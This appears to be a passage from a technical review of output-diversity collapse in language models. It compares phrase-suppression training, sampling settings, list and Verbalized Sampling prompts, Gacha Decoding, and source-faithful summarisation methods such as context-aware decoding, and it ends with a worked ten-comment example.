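| Gemma 3 12B | Listed phrases removed | Writing quality | Quality of long stories | Lexical diversity |
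|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO removed more of the phrases than DPO did and damaged the writing much less. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, it removed only 66% of them, because the researchers had to restrict training to the final layer to keep the text from degrading. Language models judged the quality in all these tests, so human readers might rank the results differently.

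The removal figures cover only phrases on the list. The replacements come from the model's next choices, so another overused name could replace "Elara" without affecting the score. Lexical diversity barely changed, which is somewhat reassuring, but a new count of overused phrases would be a better check. Changing names and phrases also may not make whole answers more varied, since a story can keep the same plot when its heroine's name changes from Elara to Freya.

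### The human rate or elimination

Boggia argues that developers should aim for the human rate in each genre, and the evidence supports this for patterns and punctuation with ordinary uses. For example, "The drug did not cure the patients but slowed the disease" corrects a belief that a reader may well hold, and a model that could not write it would be less precise. Similarly, Opus 5.5's near-total avoidance of em dashes is as far from normal human writing as overuse would be, and it did little to reduce the total number of tells.

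The human rate is hard to measure, however. When two people checked Boggia's Italian detector by hand, 82% of the cases it flagged in model text were real, but only 17% of those in human text were. Most of the cases flagged in human text were ordinary contrasts that used the same words. The true human rates may therefore be well below 12 or 14 per 10,000 words, although the detector also missed about half of the real cases. A developer who tuned an adapter to the measured rate could leave too many empty corrections in place. Checking samples by hand to see whether each correction is needed would be more reliable than matching that rate.

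People almost never write some phrases, such as a goblin metaphor in a bug report. For these, matching the human rate is nearly the same as removing the phrase. A soft ban is still preferable to a complete one because it can leave the phrase available on request. In Antislop's tests, a ban strength of 0.4 removed about 90% of the listed phrases from ordinary stories but still allowed them when the prompt asked for them.

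Training away the last few cases can also harm the writing. When Paech and colleagues removed the margin that determines when FTPO stops, suppression rose from 85% to 98%, but writing quality fell from 68 to 20. A developer would do better to accept some remaining cases and then count all overused phrases again, since the model may now overuse phrases that weren't on the old list.

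## Sampling settings and prompts that draw out varied answers

A user who wants a different answer, and not just the same one without stock phrases, can change the sampling settings or the prompt without retraining the model. Sampling settings change how the software draws from the probabilities the model has computed, while a new prompt changes the probabilities themselves.

### Temperature, nucleus sampling and min-p

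A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, while top-p and min-p discard the least likely ones. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most probable token's. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

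Suppose a collapsed model is completing "Time is a". It gives "river" 98%, "thief" 1% and "loom" 0.5%, and divides the last 0.5% equally among 5,000 tokens that make no sense there. The table shows what happens if the software applies the temperature first, then either nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 or min-p with a fraction of 0.05.

| Setting | River | Thief | Loom | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
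| Temperature 1 | 98% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Temperature 1, nucleus | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 1, min-p | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 2 | 16.1% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 81.2% |
| Temperature 2, nucleus | 16.9% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 80.2% |
| Temperature 2, min-p | 85.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0% |

At a temperature of 1, nucleus sampling and min-p both remove the good alternatives along with the nonsense. Raising the temperature to 2 makes "river" only about 10 times as likely as "thief", down from 98 times, but the nonsense tokens gain far more probability in total because there are so many of them. Together they now hold most of the probability, so nucleus sampling keeps most of them. Min-p removes them all because each is much less likely than "river", but "river" still gets 85% of the remaining probability.

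Longer texts make the problem worse. A new idea may depend on only one or two tokens, but an error can occur at any token in the text. If each token has a 1% chance of being nonsense, only about 37% of 100-token texts will be free of nonsense. A badly collapsed model therefore tends to produce errors before new ideas.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show how extreme the collapse can be. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. In some of their tests, the scores of the two leading tokens differed by more than 14, or odds of over a million to one. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70–30 split would take a temperature of 14 / log(0.7/0.3), or about 16.5, but users can set it no higher than 2.

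Experiments with milder collapse show the same trade-off. *DiffSampling* (2025) tested nucleus sampling on summaries. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 barely changed quality, but raising it to 2 lowered one quality score from 0.22 to 0.10. The wording became more varied, but semantic diversity fell from 0.92 to 0.74.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the open model GPT-OSS-120B in *Gacha Decoding*, computing Vendi diversity scores only from answers whose quality was above 95% of the average for ordinary sampling. Raising the temperature to 3 and sampling from only the 20 most likely tokens increased the score from 2.4 to 3.5 on everyday chat requests. But it cut the score from 5.3 to 0.4 on stories, because hardly any were still good enough to count.

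Min-p's apparent advantage comes mostly from limiting the damage that high temperatures cause. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) examined human ratings and found that min-p beat ordinary and nucleus sampling mainly at settings where every method did worse than at a temperature of 1. A user who stays near 1 gains nothing from min-p. *Control the Temperature* (2025) reports a better trade-off than min-p on mathematics problems, using a classifier to choose between greedy and high-temperature sampling at each token. But the classifier needs the model's internal states, which users of commercial models cannot access.

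Many users cannot change the temperature, so they must rely mainly on the prompt to get varied answers. Geng and colleagues could not set it for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on, and many of the services Parikh tested ignored the setting.

### Asking for one answer, a list or a distribution

To explain why Verbalized Sampling asks for probabilities as well as several answers, Zhang and colleagues compare three kinds of prompt.

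| Prompt | Example | What a fully collapsed model gives |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Tell me a joke about coffee" | The same joke every time |
| List | "Tell me 5 jokes about coffee" | The same five jokes every time |
| Distribution | "Tell 5 jokes about coffee with their probabilities" | The same five jokes and probabilities every time |

They argue that each prompt has its own mode. Suppose the model has collapsed so completely that it always returns the most probable text for a prompt. For the direct prompt, that text is a single joke. For the list prompt, it is a list of k jokes, and a user who picks one at random has a 1/k chance of getting each. For the distribution prompt, the text also includes a probability for each joke, so the user can pick in proportion to those numbers. If the list contained every possible joke and the numbers matched the base model's probabilities, this procedure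 would reproduce the base model's distribution exactly. If each number were off by at most ε, each joke's final probability would also be off by at most ε.

The proof shows only that the prompt could recover the base model's variety. Five jokes are a tiny fraction of all possible jokes, and the numbers may be inaccurate. The more robust part of the argument, which also applies to lists, is that a model writing its second joke has the first in its context and can avoid repeating it, whereas separate calls don't share context.

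A full prompt instructs the model to generate five responses to each request, each with a text and a numeric probability. The model is to sample them at random from the full distribution, or from its tails so that every probability is below 0.10. Suppose the user then asks for a joke about coffee and gets the following.

| Joke | Stated probability | After rescaling | Range for the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
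| Coffee reports a mugging | 0.12 | 40% | 0 to 0.40 |
| Espresso feels "depresso" | 0.08 | 27% | 0.40 to 0.67 |
| Decaf loses its job | 0.06 | 20% | 0.67 to 0.87 |
| A bean fears the daily grind | 0.03 | 10% | 0.87 to 0.97 |
| A teapot joins a support group | 0.01 | 3% | 0.97 to 1 |

The stated probabilities add up to 0.30, so the user divides each by 0.30. A random number generator then gives 0.72, which selects the joke about decaf. Always taking the most probable candidate would produce the mugging joke again. A user who wants something unusual can choose among the jokes with equal probability, or use the version with the 0.10 limit, which should exclude the mugging joke.

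Zhang and colleagues also test two variants. In one, the model reasons step by step before writing the candidates. In the other, the user asks for five candidates, then five more in the same conversation, so the model can see all its earlier answers.

### How much more variety it gives

In the creative writing tests, every method produced 30 answers per topic, but the amount of text generated differed. The direct prompt took 30 calls, while the list prompt and basic Verbalized Sampling took six calls with five candidates each. With either of these two methods, a user who needs only one joke still has to generate five. The table gives mean embedding distances, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the models.

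| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Direct, with reasoning | 12.2 | 23.2 | 39.9 |
| One answer per turn | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| List | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Verbalized Sampling, with reasoning | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |
| Verbalized Sampling, several turns | 23.2 | 36.0 | 62.8 |

The paper's headline result is that basic Verbalized Sampling produces 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of the direct prompt. Compared with simply asking for a list, the gain is only 6% to 20%. Asking for a list achieves about 59% of the improvement over the direct prompt on stories, 66% on poems and 89% on jokes.

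People also noticed the difference when they rated how dissimilar pairs of texts were on a scale from 1 to 4. The average for poems rose from 1.90 with the direct prompt to 2.39 with Verbalized Sampling, which appears to be the 25.7% gain in human ratings that the paper reports. The gain was 12% for stories and 64% for jokes. Lists scored 2.07 for poems, 2.76 for stories and 2.93 for jokes, the last of which is close to Verbalized Sampling's 3.01. These ratings do not show that people liked the more varied texts better.

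Verbalized Sampling sometimes lowered quality, as scored by a model judge. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote stories, the method raised its diversity score from 24.8 to 49.0 but lowered its quality score from 63.0 to 58.2. Llama 3.1 70B's quality fell from 43.8 to 37.8, while that of OpenAI's o3 rose slightly. In a comparison of only four models, the larger ones generally benefited more. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and lost less quality.

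Zhang and colleagues compared Verbalized Sampling with a base model using Tulu 3, an openly released family built on Llama 3.1 70B. The base model scored 45.4 for diversity on poems. After DPO, the model scored 10.8 with direct prompts and about 30 with Verbalized Sampling, or 66.8% of the base model's score. Since direct prompts already kept 23.8% of that score, Verbalized Sampling recovered a little over half of the lost diversity.

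When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of candidates per call from 1 to 20 for poems, diversity increased but quality fell, so they used five for creative writing. They used 20 for short factual answers. On 40 questions such as "Name a US state", 100 answers to the direct prompt covered 10% of the correct answers. Asking for lists covered 64%, basic Verbalized Sampling 67% and the multi-turn version 71%. Correctness fell only from 100% to 96%.

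A lower probability limit in the prompt usually increased variety. But on the factual questions, coverage for GPT-4.1 peaked at a limit of around 0.1 and fell at lower limits. Limits below 0.01 often produced empty answers, because few correct answers are that rare.

### Tests by other researchers

Later studies confirm that asking for several answers at once draws out varied answers, but they cast doubt on the need to ask for probabilities too. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models for up to 100 answers to simple questions. Compared with a plain list prompt, asking for probabilities lowered GPT-4o's coverage from 92.8% to 87.2% and raised a small Llama model's coverage slightly, from 92.4% to 93.8%.

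Geng and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Qwen 3.5 family, on chat requests, stories and prompts for image generators. Plain lists often beat Verbalized Sampling and the other published methods they tried. They suggest this is because they tuned the length of the lists and generated up to 512 answers per prompt, far more than most earlier studies. Their wording may also have contributed, since they asked for lists of distinct and varied answers, while Zhang and colleagues asked only for a certain number of answers.

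Larger models also had a less consistent advantage in these tests. Across five Qwen 3.5 models, Verbalized Sampling did not consistently produce more variety in the models that were better at following instructions. The earlier result measured the gain over direct prompting, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other.

A user who wants variety should therefore start with a prompt that asks for a list of different answers. Also asking the model for the probability of each answer takes little effort and may help, but the evidence does not show that this is generally better than the list prompt alone on current models.

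### Whether the stated probabilities mean anything

The best evidence that models' stated probabilities reflect how often answers appear in web text comes from a test on US states. Zhang and colleagues asked two models to list every possible answer to "Name a US state" with its probability, then compared these probabilities with how often each name occurs in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents. The KL divergence from the web frequencies was 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.44 if every state were given the same probability. The models' probabilities therefore carried information about which states people mention most.

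RedPajama is only a stand-in for the models' actual training data. Counts of "New York" and "Georgia" also include mentions of New York City and the country of Georgia, and a name may appear more or less often in web pages than it does as an answer to the question. Zhang and colleagues call the test a proof of concept.

Opinion surveys are a harder test because they record real human answers. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state how the population would answer 100 questions from US surveys. Its average error was 22%, meaning that 22% of the responses would have had to move to another option to match the survey. When the model instead answered as 100 simulated people, the error was 46%. Researchers who need a separate answer for each simulated person can shuffle the options and rephrase the question between calls, which cut that error by 21%.

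For jokes and stories, the stated probabilities cannot be literal, because a particular 200-word story has an almost negligible chance of appearing in any distribution. A stated probability of 0.12 can at best mean that the story is fairly typical. Zhang and colleagues tried seven definitions of the number, including a percentage, a confidence score and a measure of how predictable the text is, and none was significantly better overall. Their creative writing results did not use the numbers, since every candidate counted equally towards the diversity score.

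Weighting by probability didn't help in simulated conversations about donating to charity either. The simulated donations matched real ones more closely when the software gave each candidate an equal chance than when it used the stated probabilities. But the two versions also differed in how many candidates the model wrote.

Related research examines how well models estimate the chance that their answers are correct. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) found that models' confidence was more realistic when they stated probabilities for a whole set of answers than for a single answer. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes an exception for a small Qwen model on olympiad mathematics. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini's stated probabilities were overconfident and repeated sampling gave better estimates, but for GPT-5.4-nano, repeated sampling was more overconfident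 than stated probabilities. Stated probabilities are therefore useful as a rough ranking, but anyone who needs accurate figures should check them against real data.

### Random choices from outside the model

A model that can list good options may still be bad at choosing among them. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it picked 42 in 78% of cases. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of cases.

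Geng and colleagues therefore leave the choices to a random number generator. In their method, Gacha Decoding, the model first lists the decisions that will shape an answer. For a story about a dog, these might be the setting, the dog's role and the narrator. The model then lists options for the first decision, and the generator picks one, with each option equally likely. Next, the model lists options for the second decision that fit the choice already made, and the process repeats until every decision is made. The model then drafts several complete plans, the generator picks one, and the model writes the story.

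Three decisions with six options each allow 216 combinations, many more than a model could list well in one answer. Early choices also lead to later options that would not otherwise come up. If the generator picks ancient Rome, the next list may include gladiators.

The table shows what each part of the method contributes for Claude Opus 4.8. The figures are Vendi scores for 128 answers per prompt, after removing low-quality ones.

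| Method | Chat requests | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| Decisions made independently of one another | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| Random choice from a list of complete plans | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| Model chooses from its own options | 5.3 | 6.8 |

Letting the model choose reduced variety the most, because it tended to pick options near the middle of its lists. The full method also worked with greedy choice, where the only randomness comes from the generator. On chat requests, about 55 of its answers were as varied as 256 from list prompts, and about 12 were as varied as 256 from Verbalized Sampling.

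These comparisons count finished answers and leave out the extra planning that each one requires. Choosing with equal chances also makes rare options as common as typical ones, which suits brainstorming but would badly distort a simulated survey. A user can do the same in an ordinary chat by asking for six settings, rolling a die to pick one, then asking for six characters who fit it and rolling again.

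### Whether prompting can repair collapse

These results seem to conflict with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without changing the model's weights. But the only remedy they tested was suppressing the models' written reasoning. They did not test lists, distributions or outside randomness.

The Tulu 3 experiment shows that a different prompt can draw much more variety from the same weights. None of these studies tested Verbalized Sampling on the Olmo 3 models, so how much it would increase variety there is unknown.

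The evidence supports a weaker version of Karouzos and colleagues' claim, which is that prompting restores only part of the lost variety. Verbalized Sampling still fell well short of the Tulu base model's variety. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaced some layers of trained models with the same layers from their base models, then used the same Verbalized Sampling prompt on the original and modified models. In all three model families tested, the modified models gave more varied answers and remained highly accurate. Prompting also helps only the people who use it, so people who send a plain request for a coffee joke will keep getting the same one.

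## Keeping a source's distinctive content when summarising or revising

Keeping a writer's distinctive content, meaning the claims, reasons, details and wording that nobody could guess from the topic alone, takes methods that tie the output to the source. Prompts that draw out varied answers do not do this, because they make a model's outputs differ from one another without making any of them more faithful to the source. Ten summaries of a report could each stress a different finding and still all omit the warning that mattered most to its author, even though ten nearly identical summaries could all include it.

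### Asking a model to preserve the writer's voice

The simplest way to keep a source's distinctive content is to ask the model to preserve it. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen tested such a request on 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, from Reddit, oral histories and similar collections. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote every story under three prompts. The first was to improve the story while preserving its meaning, the second was only to rewrite it, and the third was to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

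Van Nuenen compared each rewrite with its original on 13 markers of style, such as sentence length, commas, contractions, first-person pronouns and vocabulary variety. The table gives the average size of the changes in standard deviations, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

| Model | Rewrite | Improve | Preserve the voice | Reduction from "improve" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 38% |
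| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 1.29 | 0.93 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.57 | 1.45 | 0.97 | 33% |
| Average | 1.16 | 1.11 | 0.76 | 32% |

When the prompt asked for an improvement, each of the 13 markers moved in the same direction in all three models. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67% and one measure of vocabulary variety by 53%. The results were almost the same when the word "improve" was removed from the prompt.

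Asking the models to keep the author's voice reduced the changes by about a third but mostly left their direction the same. The exceptions were that GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly increased the number of contractions and shortened the sentences, which looks like overcorrection. According to the paper's abstract, the instruction preserves the direction of change, but this holds for only 85% of the markers.

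The instruction limited what the models added more than what they removed. It cut the increases in emotion words and word length by about 55%, but the losses of first-person pronouns and function words by only 10% to 15%. Connectives such as "because" and "therefore" also declined despite the instruction. Losing these words could affect content as well as style, since they often introduce a writer's reasons. But a rewrite can keep a reason without the connective, and the study did not count reasons.

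In one case, the instruction to preserve the narrator's voice seems to have encouraged embellishment. The narrator had messaged a stranger who seemed unhappy, explaining that they love to keep everyone around them happy, including strangers. Claude's version added "Something inside me shifted" and "Maybe especially strangers," which replaced the narrator's own voice with a more literary one.

Another test measured how often rewrites could be matched to their originals by style alone. With the plain request for improvement, 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites were matched correctly, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% by chance. The stories were short, so even a human editor's versions might be hard to match, and the study did not include a human editor for comparison.

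All three prompts asked for a complete new version of the text. None gave the model samples of the author's other writing, named the features to keep, or limited the model to particular corrections. A writer could instead ask for a list of proposed changes and accept them one at a time, so that every other sentence stays as it was. This suggestion is an inference from the results. The writer would still have to read each change, since even grammar-only edits can alter a claim.

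### Editing a model's draft by hand

Writers can also let the model write a draft and then restore their own style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied this by giving 81 people writing tasks where personal style matters, such as wedding vows and apology letters. In some tasks, participants listed details, OpenAI's o4-mini turned these into a draft, and the participants edited it. In others, they wrote the whole text themselves.

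The researchers measured style with an encoder that places texts by the same author close together. Participants' edits moved the drafts toward their own unassisted writing by 0.55 standard deviations. The edits moved each draft closer to its editor's style than to other people's, so participants were not just making the text sound more human. One participant changed "cozy" to "comfortable", and another cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man".

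Even so, the edited texts remained closer to model-written text than to the participants' own writing, by 1.43 standard deviations. They also resembled other participants' edited texts more than their own authors' unassisted writing. The edited texts varied more than the model's drafts but less than the texts people wrote alone.

The participants did not notice this gap. They rated their edited texts and the texts they had written alone as equally representative of their style, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the encoder's scores (0.24). They may have overlooked traces of the model's style, or the encoder may respond to features that people don't consider part of their voice.

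The gap may also be smaller than it appears. Participants did different tasks with and without the model, so part of the measured distance could come from differences between the tasks, such as writing vows and writing an apology. They also used invented details and knew nobody would receive the letters, so they had less reason to edit thoroughly.

Participants reported correcting facts in about 31% of the documents, and one replaced "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call". Only the writer could have made that correction, because the model had filled in a likely detail that it hadn't been given. A writer who starts with their own draft already has the distinctive content on the page, though Baumler and colleagues did not compare this approach with editing a model's draft.

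### Combining positions before writing the summary

Summarising many sources involves deciding what they say collectively and then putting it into words. Belief-level aggregation separates these two tasks. Aghaebe and colleagues applied it in four steps to film reviews, averaging 94 per film.

1. **Extract the positions.** A large Qwen model reads each review and records whether it is positive or negative about seven aspects of the film: plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success.
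2. **Combine them.** A program considers every way of marking the seven aspects as good or bad, and picks the set of marks that disagrees least with the critics in total.
3. **Put each mark into words.** The model being tested turns each mark into a sentence, for example that the pacing is uneven.
4. **Write the summary.** The same model joins the seven sentences into a paragraph without seeing the reviews.

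In the second step, the program simply marks an aspect as good if the critics' average score for it is above one half. Let c be a critic's score for the aspect, from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Marking the aspect as good adds Σ(1 − c) to the total disagreement, and marking it as bad adds Σ c, where the sums run over all the critics who mentioned it. Each aspect contributes separately, so the program can choose the smaller sum for each one, and Σ(1 − c) is smaller when the average score is above one half.

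With simple positive and negative scores, this method is a majority vote on each aspect. If 55 critics admire the acting and 45 find it wooden, the result is "good", the same as if all 100 had admired it. Only an exact tie gives a mixed result. The formula in Aghaebe and colleagues' appendix therefore does not support their description of the method as an alternative to majority voting.

The researchers compared this with a prompt that gave the model all the reviews and asked for one summary reflecting the full range of opinion. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of 10 for how many important opinions they covered and how clearly they expressed disagreement.

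| Model | Coverage, direct | Coverage, merged | Disagreement, direct | Disagreement, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.45 | 6.89 | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.84 | 7.21 | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.09 | 7.03 | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.17 | 7.13 | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 7.03 | 6.88 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

Merging helped the Llama models greatly, made little difference to the Qwen models and made GPT-5 worse at expressing disagreement. Part of the Llama models' gain came from avoiding failures like the one in the paper's example, where both Llama models responded to the direct prompt with programming instructions instead of a summary. It also helped that the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had already processed the reviews for them.

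Merged summaries scored surprisingly well on disagreement, given that the merging step discards most of it. The judge may have given credit for contrasts between aspects. A typical merged summary of the film *The Words* praised the performances and visuals but faulted the plot and pacing, and it did not show that critics disagreed about any of these things.

The merged summaries of *The Words* also lost what was distinctive about the film. GPT-5's direct summary mentioned literary plagiarism, the story-within-a-story structure and praise for Jeremy Irons. Its merged summary mentioned none of them, because the extraction step had recorded only an aspect and a verdict. What the first step records therefore matters more for distinctive content than the order of the steps. A better version would keep the reason for each position and the number of people who hold it, but the study did not test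 this.

A fixed list of categories can also hide differences between the arguments themselves. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models classify 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. All four identified support or opposition with 93% to 96% accuracy, but they organised the arguments very differently. When the models could name the main argument freely, GPT-5.4 used an average of 237 labels and Mistral Medium used 137. Some of these differences were probably only differences in wording.

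The researchers then made the models choose from 17 categories that nutrition experts had written. After that, the four models never gave three or four different readings of the same comment, but the comments were as complex as before. A comment that makes two arguments still gets one label, so the other argument isn't recorded. An organiser who checks only whether a model has counted supporters and opponents correctly would not notice the omission.

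Another approach gives the model only some of the opinions, in their original wording. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) selects representative opinions across sentiments and topics. This can stop a large majority from crowding out a smaller group, but a reason given by only one person may not represent any group, so it could be left out.

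### Scoring a sentence by what the source adds

Stock sentences survive in summaries partly because they are probable whatever the source contains. One way to find them is to compare a sentence's probability with and without the source:

score(y) = log₂ p(y given source) − log₂ p(y).

The result is in bits, and each bit means the source doubles the sentence's probability. A sentence that is equally likely without the source scores 0. Here are two invented sentences from a summary of public comments.

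| Sentence | Probability with source | Probability without source | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some residents raised concerns about access." | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 bit |
| "One resident needs the road to reach a dialysis clinic." | 0.01 | 0.00001 | about 10 bits |

Ordinary sampling would produce the stock sentence 20 times as often as the specific one. The score ranks the specific sentence higher because the source makes it 1,000 times as likely, but makes the stock sentence only twice as likely.

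Early neural chatbots often replied "I don't know", whatever the user had written, because that reply is fairly probable after almost any message. In 2016, researchers proposed choosing the reply with the greatest mutual information with the message, a measure of how much knowing one helps predict the other. "I don't know" scores badly because it fits almost any message. This method produced more varied replies, which also matched human replies better and earned higher ratings from people.

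A sentence can score high without being true, important or even readable. The false claim that the clinic has several other entrances would also be much more likely with the source than without it. A resident's phone number would score very high but does not belong in the summary. A garbled sentence with a probability of 10⁻⁹ with the source and 10⁻¹⁵ without it would score about 20 bits, twice as many as the useful one. Ranking sentences this way therefore also requires a minimum probability.

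Longer sentences also tend to score higher, because a sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. A summary still needs some low-scoring sentences, since the main point of a text is often easy to guess from its topic. The score is most useful for finding sentences that could have come from any source on the topic, so that an editor can check whether each one replaced something specific.

### Decoding with and without the source

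The same comparison can guide the choice of each token as the model writes. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which runs the model twice at every step, once with the source and once without it. The new probability of a token is proportional to

p(with source) · [p(with source) / p(without source)]^α.

The weight α controls the strength of the contrast, and Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries. The run without the source can use the same prompt with a placeholder for the document. *PrefixNLI* (2025) used "[Text omitted]".

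Suppose two possible next words have the same probabilities as the sentences in the last example. When α is 0 (ordinary sampling), the stock word is 20 times as likely as the specific one. At 0.5 they are almost equally likely, and at 1 the specific word is 25 times as likely. Unlike sharpening, the method does not favour a word merely because it is common. If the source makes no difference to the probabilities, the formula leaves them unchanged.

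One of Shi and colleagues' examples uses an article about the death of an Irish actor. With ordinary sampling, the model wrote that "Westminister actor Pat Lally" had died aged 82, details that were not in the article. With context-aware decoding, it named Glenroe and Ballykissangel, the series that had made the actor known.

Across eight models, the method improved both overlap with reference summaries and an automatic score for factual consistency. On one set of news articles, that score rose from 76.8 to 87.8 for the base model LLaMA 30B, but only from 90.4 to 93.1 for the instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 11B. Current assistants have had much more post-training, so they may gain less than the older base models did.

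The contrast can also reduce accuracy when the model needs no correction. On ordinary questions with a supporting document, the method lowered FLAN-T5 11B's accuracy from 85.5% to 82.5%. Shi and colleagues attribute this drop to the model's earlier training on the same dataset.

According to *CoRect* (2026), a later method called AdaCAD replaces the fixed α with one that changes at each token, so the source gets extra weight only where it conflicts with the model's expectations. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a bonus to the score of every token that occurs in the source. In one version, the bonus is larger when the source changes the model's predictions more. The table compares that version with the other two methods on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The last column covers questions where researchers had replaced the true answer in the document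 with a different one, so the source contradicted what the model had learned.

| Method | Factual consistency, longer news summaries | Factual consistency, one-sentence summaries | Accuracy when the source contradicts the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | 96.4 | 39.2 | 50.1% |
| AdaCAD | 85.7 | 29.2 | 73.8% |
| Context-Fidelity Boosting | 95.9 | 56.0 | 36.0% |

None of the three methods is best at everything. Boosting the source's words did well on summaries but did worst when the source contradicted what the model had learned, probably because it makes those words more likely without making the model's default answer less likely. The other two methods do both. This matters for dissenting views, which often contradict what a model has learned. Boosting also doesn't preserve the relations between words, so a summary could use "clinic", "road" and "closed" from the source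 and still get the claim wrong.

Work on these methods continues. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) aims to prevent a failure it calls "neutral regression", and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (November 2026) proposes a new form of the contrast. The summary results above come from small or old models, and they measure consistency with the source and overlap with reference summaries, not whether a rare opinion survives. The methods also need the model's full token probabilities, so people using an assistant through an ordinary chat window cannot apply them.

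### A worked example with ten comments

Anyone can use prompts alone to extract a source's claims before writing and check for them afterwards. In this invented example, a town proposes closing Mill Street to cars on Saturdays and receives these ten comments.

| No. | Comment |
|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, my kids could cycle to the market safely. |
| 2 | At last, somewhere children can ride without traffic. |
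| 3 | Please do it. A car nearly hit me there last month. |
| 4 | The café could finally put tables outside. |
| 5 | More people on foot would help my shop. |
| 6 | Good for trade, but only if my deliveries can come before 10. |
| 7 | I'm for it. The noise on Saturdays is unbearable. |
| 8 | It would be quieter and the air would be cleaner. |
| 9 | Great idea. |
| 10 | Please don't. I drive my father to the dialysis clinic on Saturdays, and Mill Street is the only way in. |

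A direct request might produce this summary: "Residents broadly support the closure, citing safety, trade and a quieter street, although some raised concerns about access." It reads well and gets the balance of opinion right. But "some" suggests that several people raised concerns when only one did, and "access" could mean anything from parking to wheelchair ramps. The council would not learn that the plan cuts off a clinic. This summary is invented, but *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that models' summaries of real people's opinions represented minority views less well.

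An ordinary accuracy check would probably not detect that a summary has left out distinctive content. *Averaging Bias* (2026), for example, uses an evaluation prompt in which a model sees the source and one sentence from the summary, then judges whether the source supports every claim in that sentence. This can catch invented claims but not omissions, because the model only checks claims that appear in the summary. A check for omissions has to start with the claims in the source and look for them in the summary.

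The alternative first extracts every distinct claim, with the numbers of the comments that make it and a few exact words from one of them. The last column shows what happened to each claim in the direct summary.

| Distinct claim | Comments | Quotation | In the direct summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The street would be safer | 1, 2, 3 | "A car nearly hit me" | Kept |
| Trade would improve | 4, 5, 6 | "help my shop" | Kept |
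| Deliveries must come before 10 | 6 | "only if my deliveries" | Missing |
| The street would be quieter | 7, 8 | "The noise on Saturdays" | Kept |
| The air would be cleaner | 8 | "the air would be cleaner" | Missing |
| Drivers could not reach the dialysis clinic | 10 | "Mill Street is the only way in" | Reduced to "access" |

Aghaebe and colleagues tested extraction before writing, but they extracted only verdicts on a fixed list of aspects. With their method, comment 10 might become a negative mark for access, or be lost if access was not on the list. Also recording the reason and a quotation should improve on this, but that is an inference. Najera and colleagues had models supply a supporting quotation with each label, but did not test whether this helped preserve claims.

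Quotations are still useful because a text search can confirm that each one appears in the comment, and checking for missing comment numbers shows whether the model skipped anyone. Here, comment 9 is missing from the table because it gives no reason, so it counts only toward the total in favour. Exact wording can also affect the outcome. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of US federal rulemaking, reports that when agencies rewrite a provision, they adopt commenters' wording 11% to 26% of the time.

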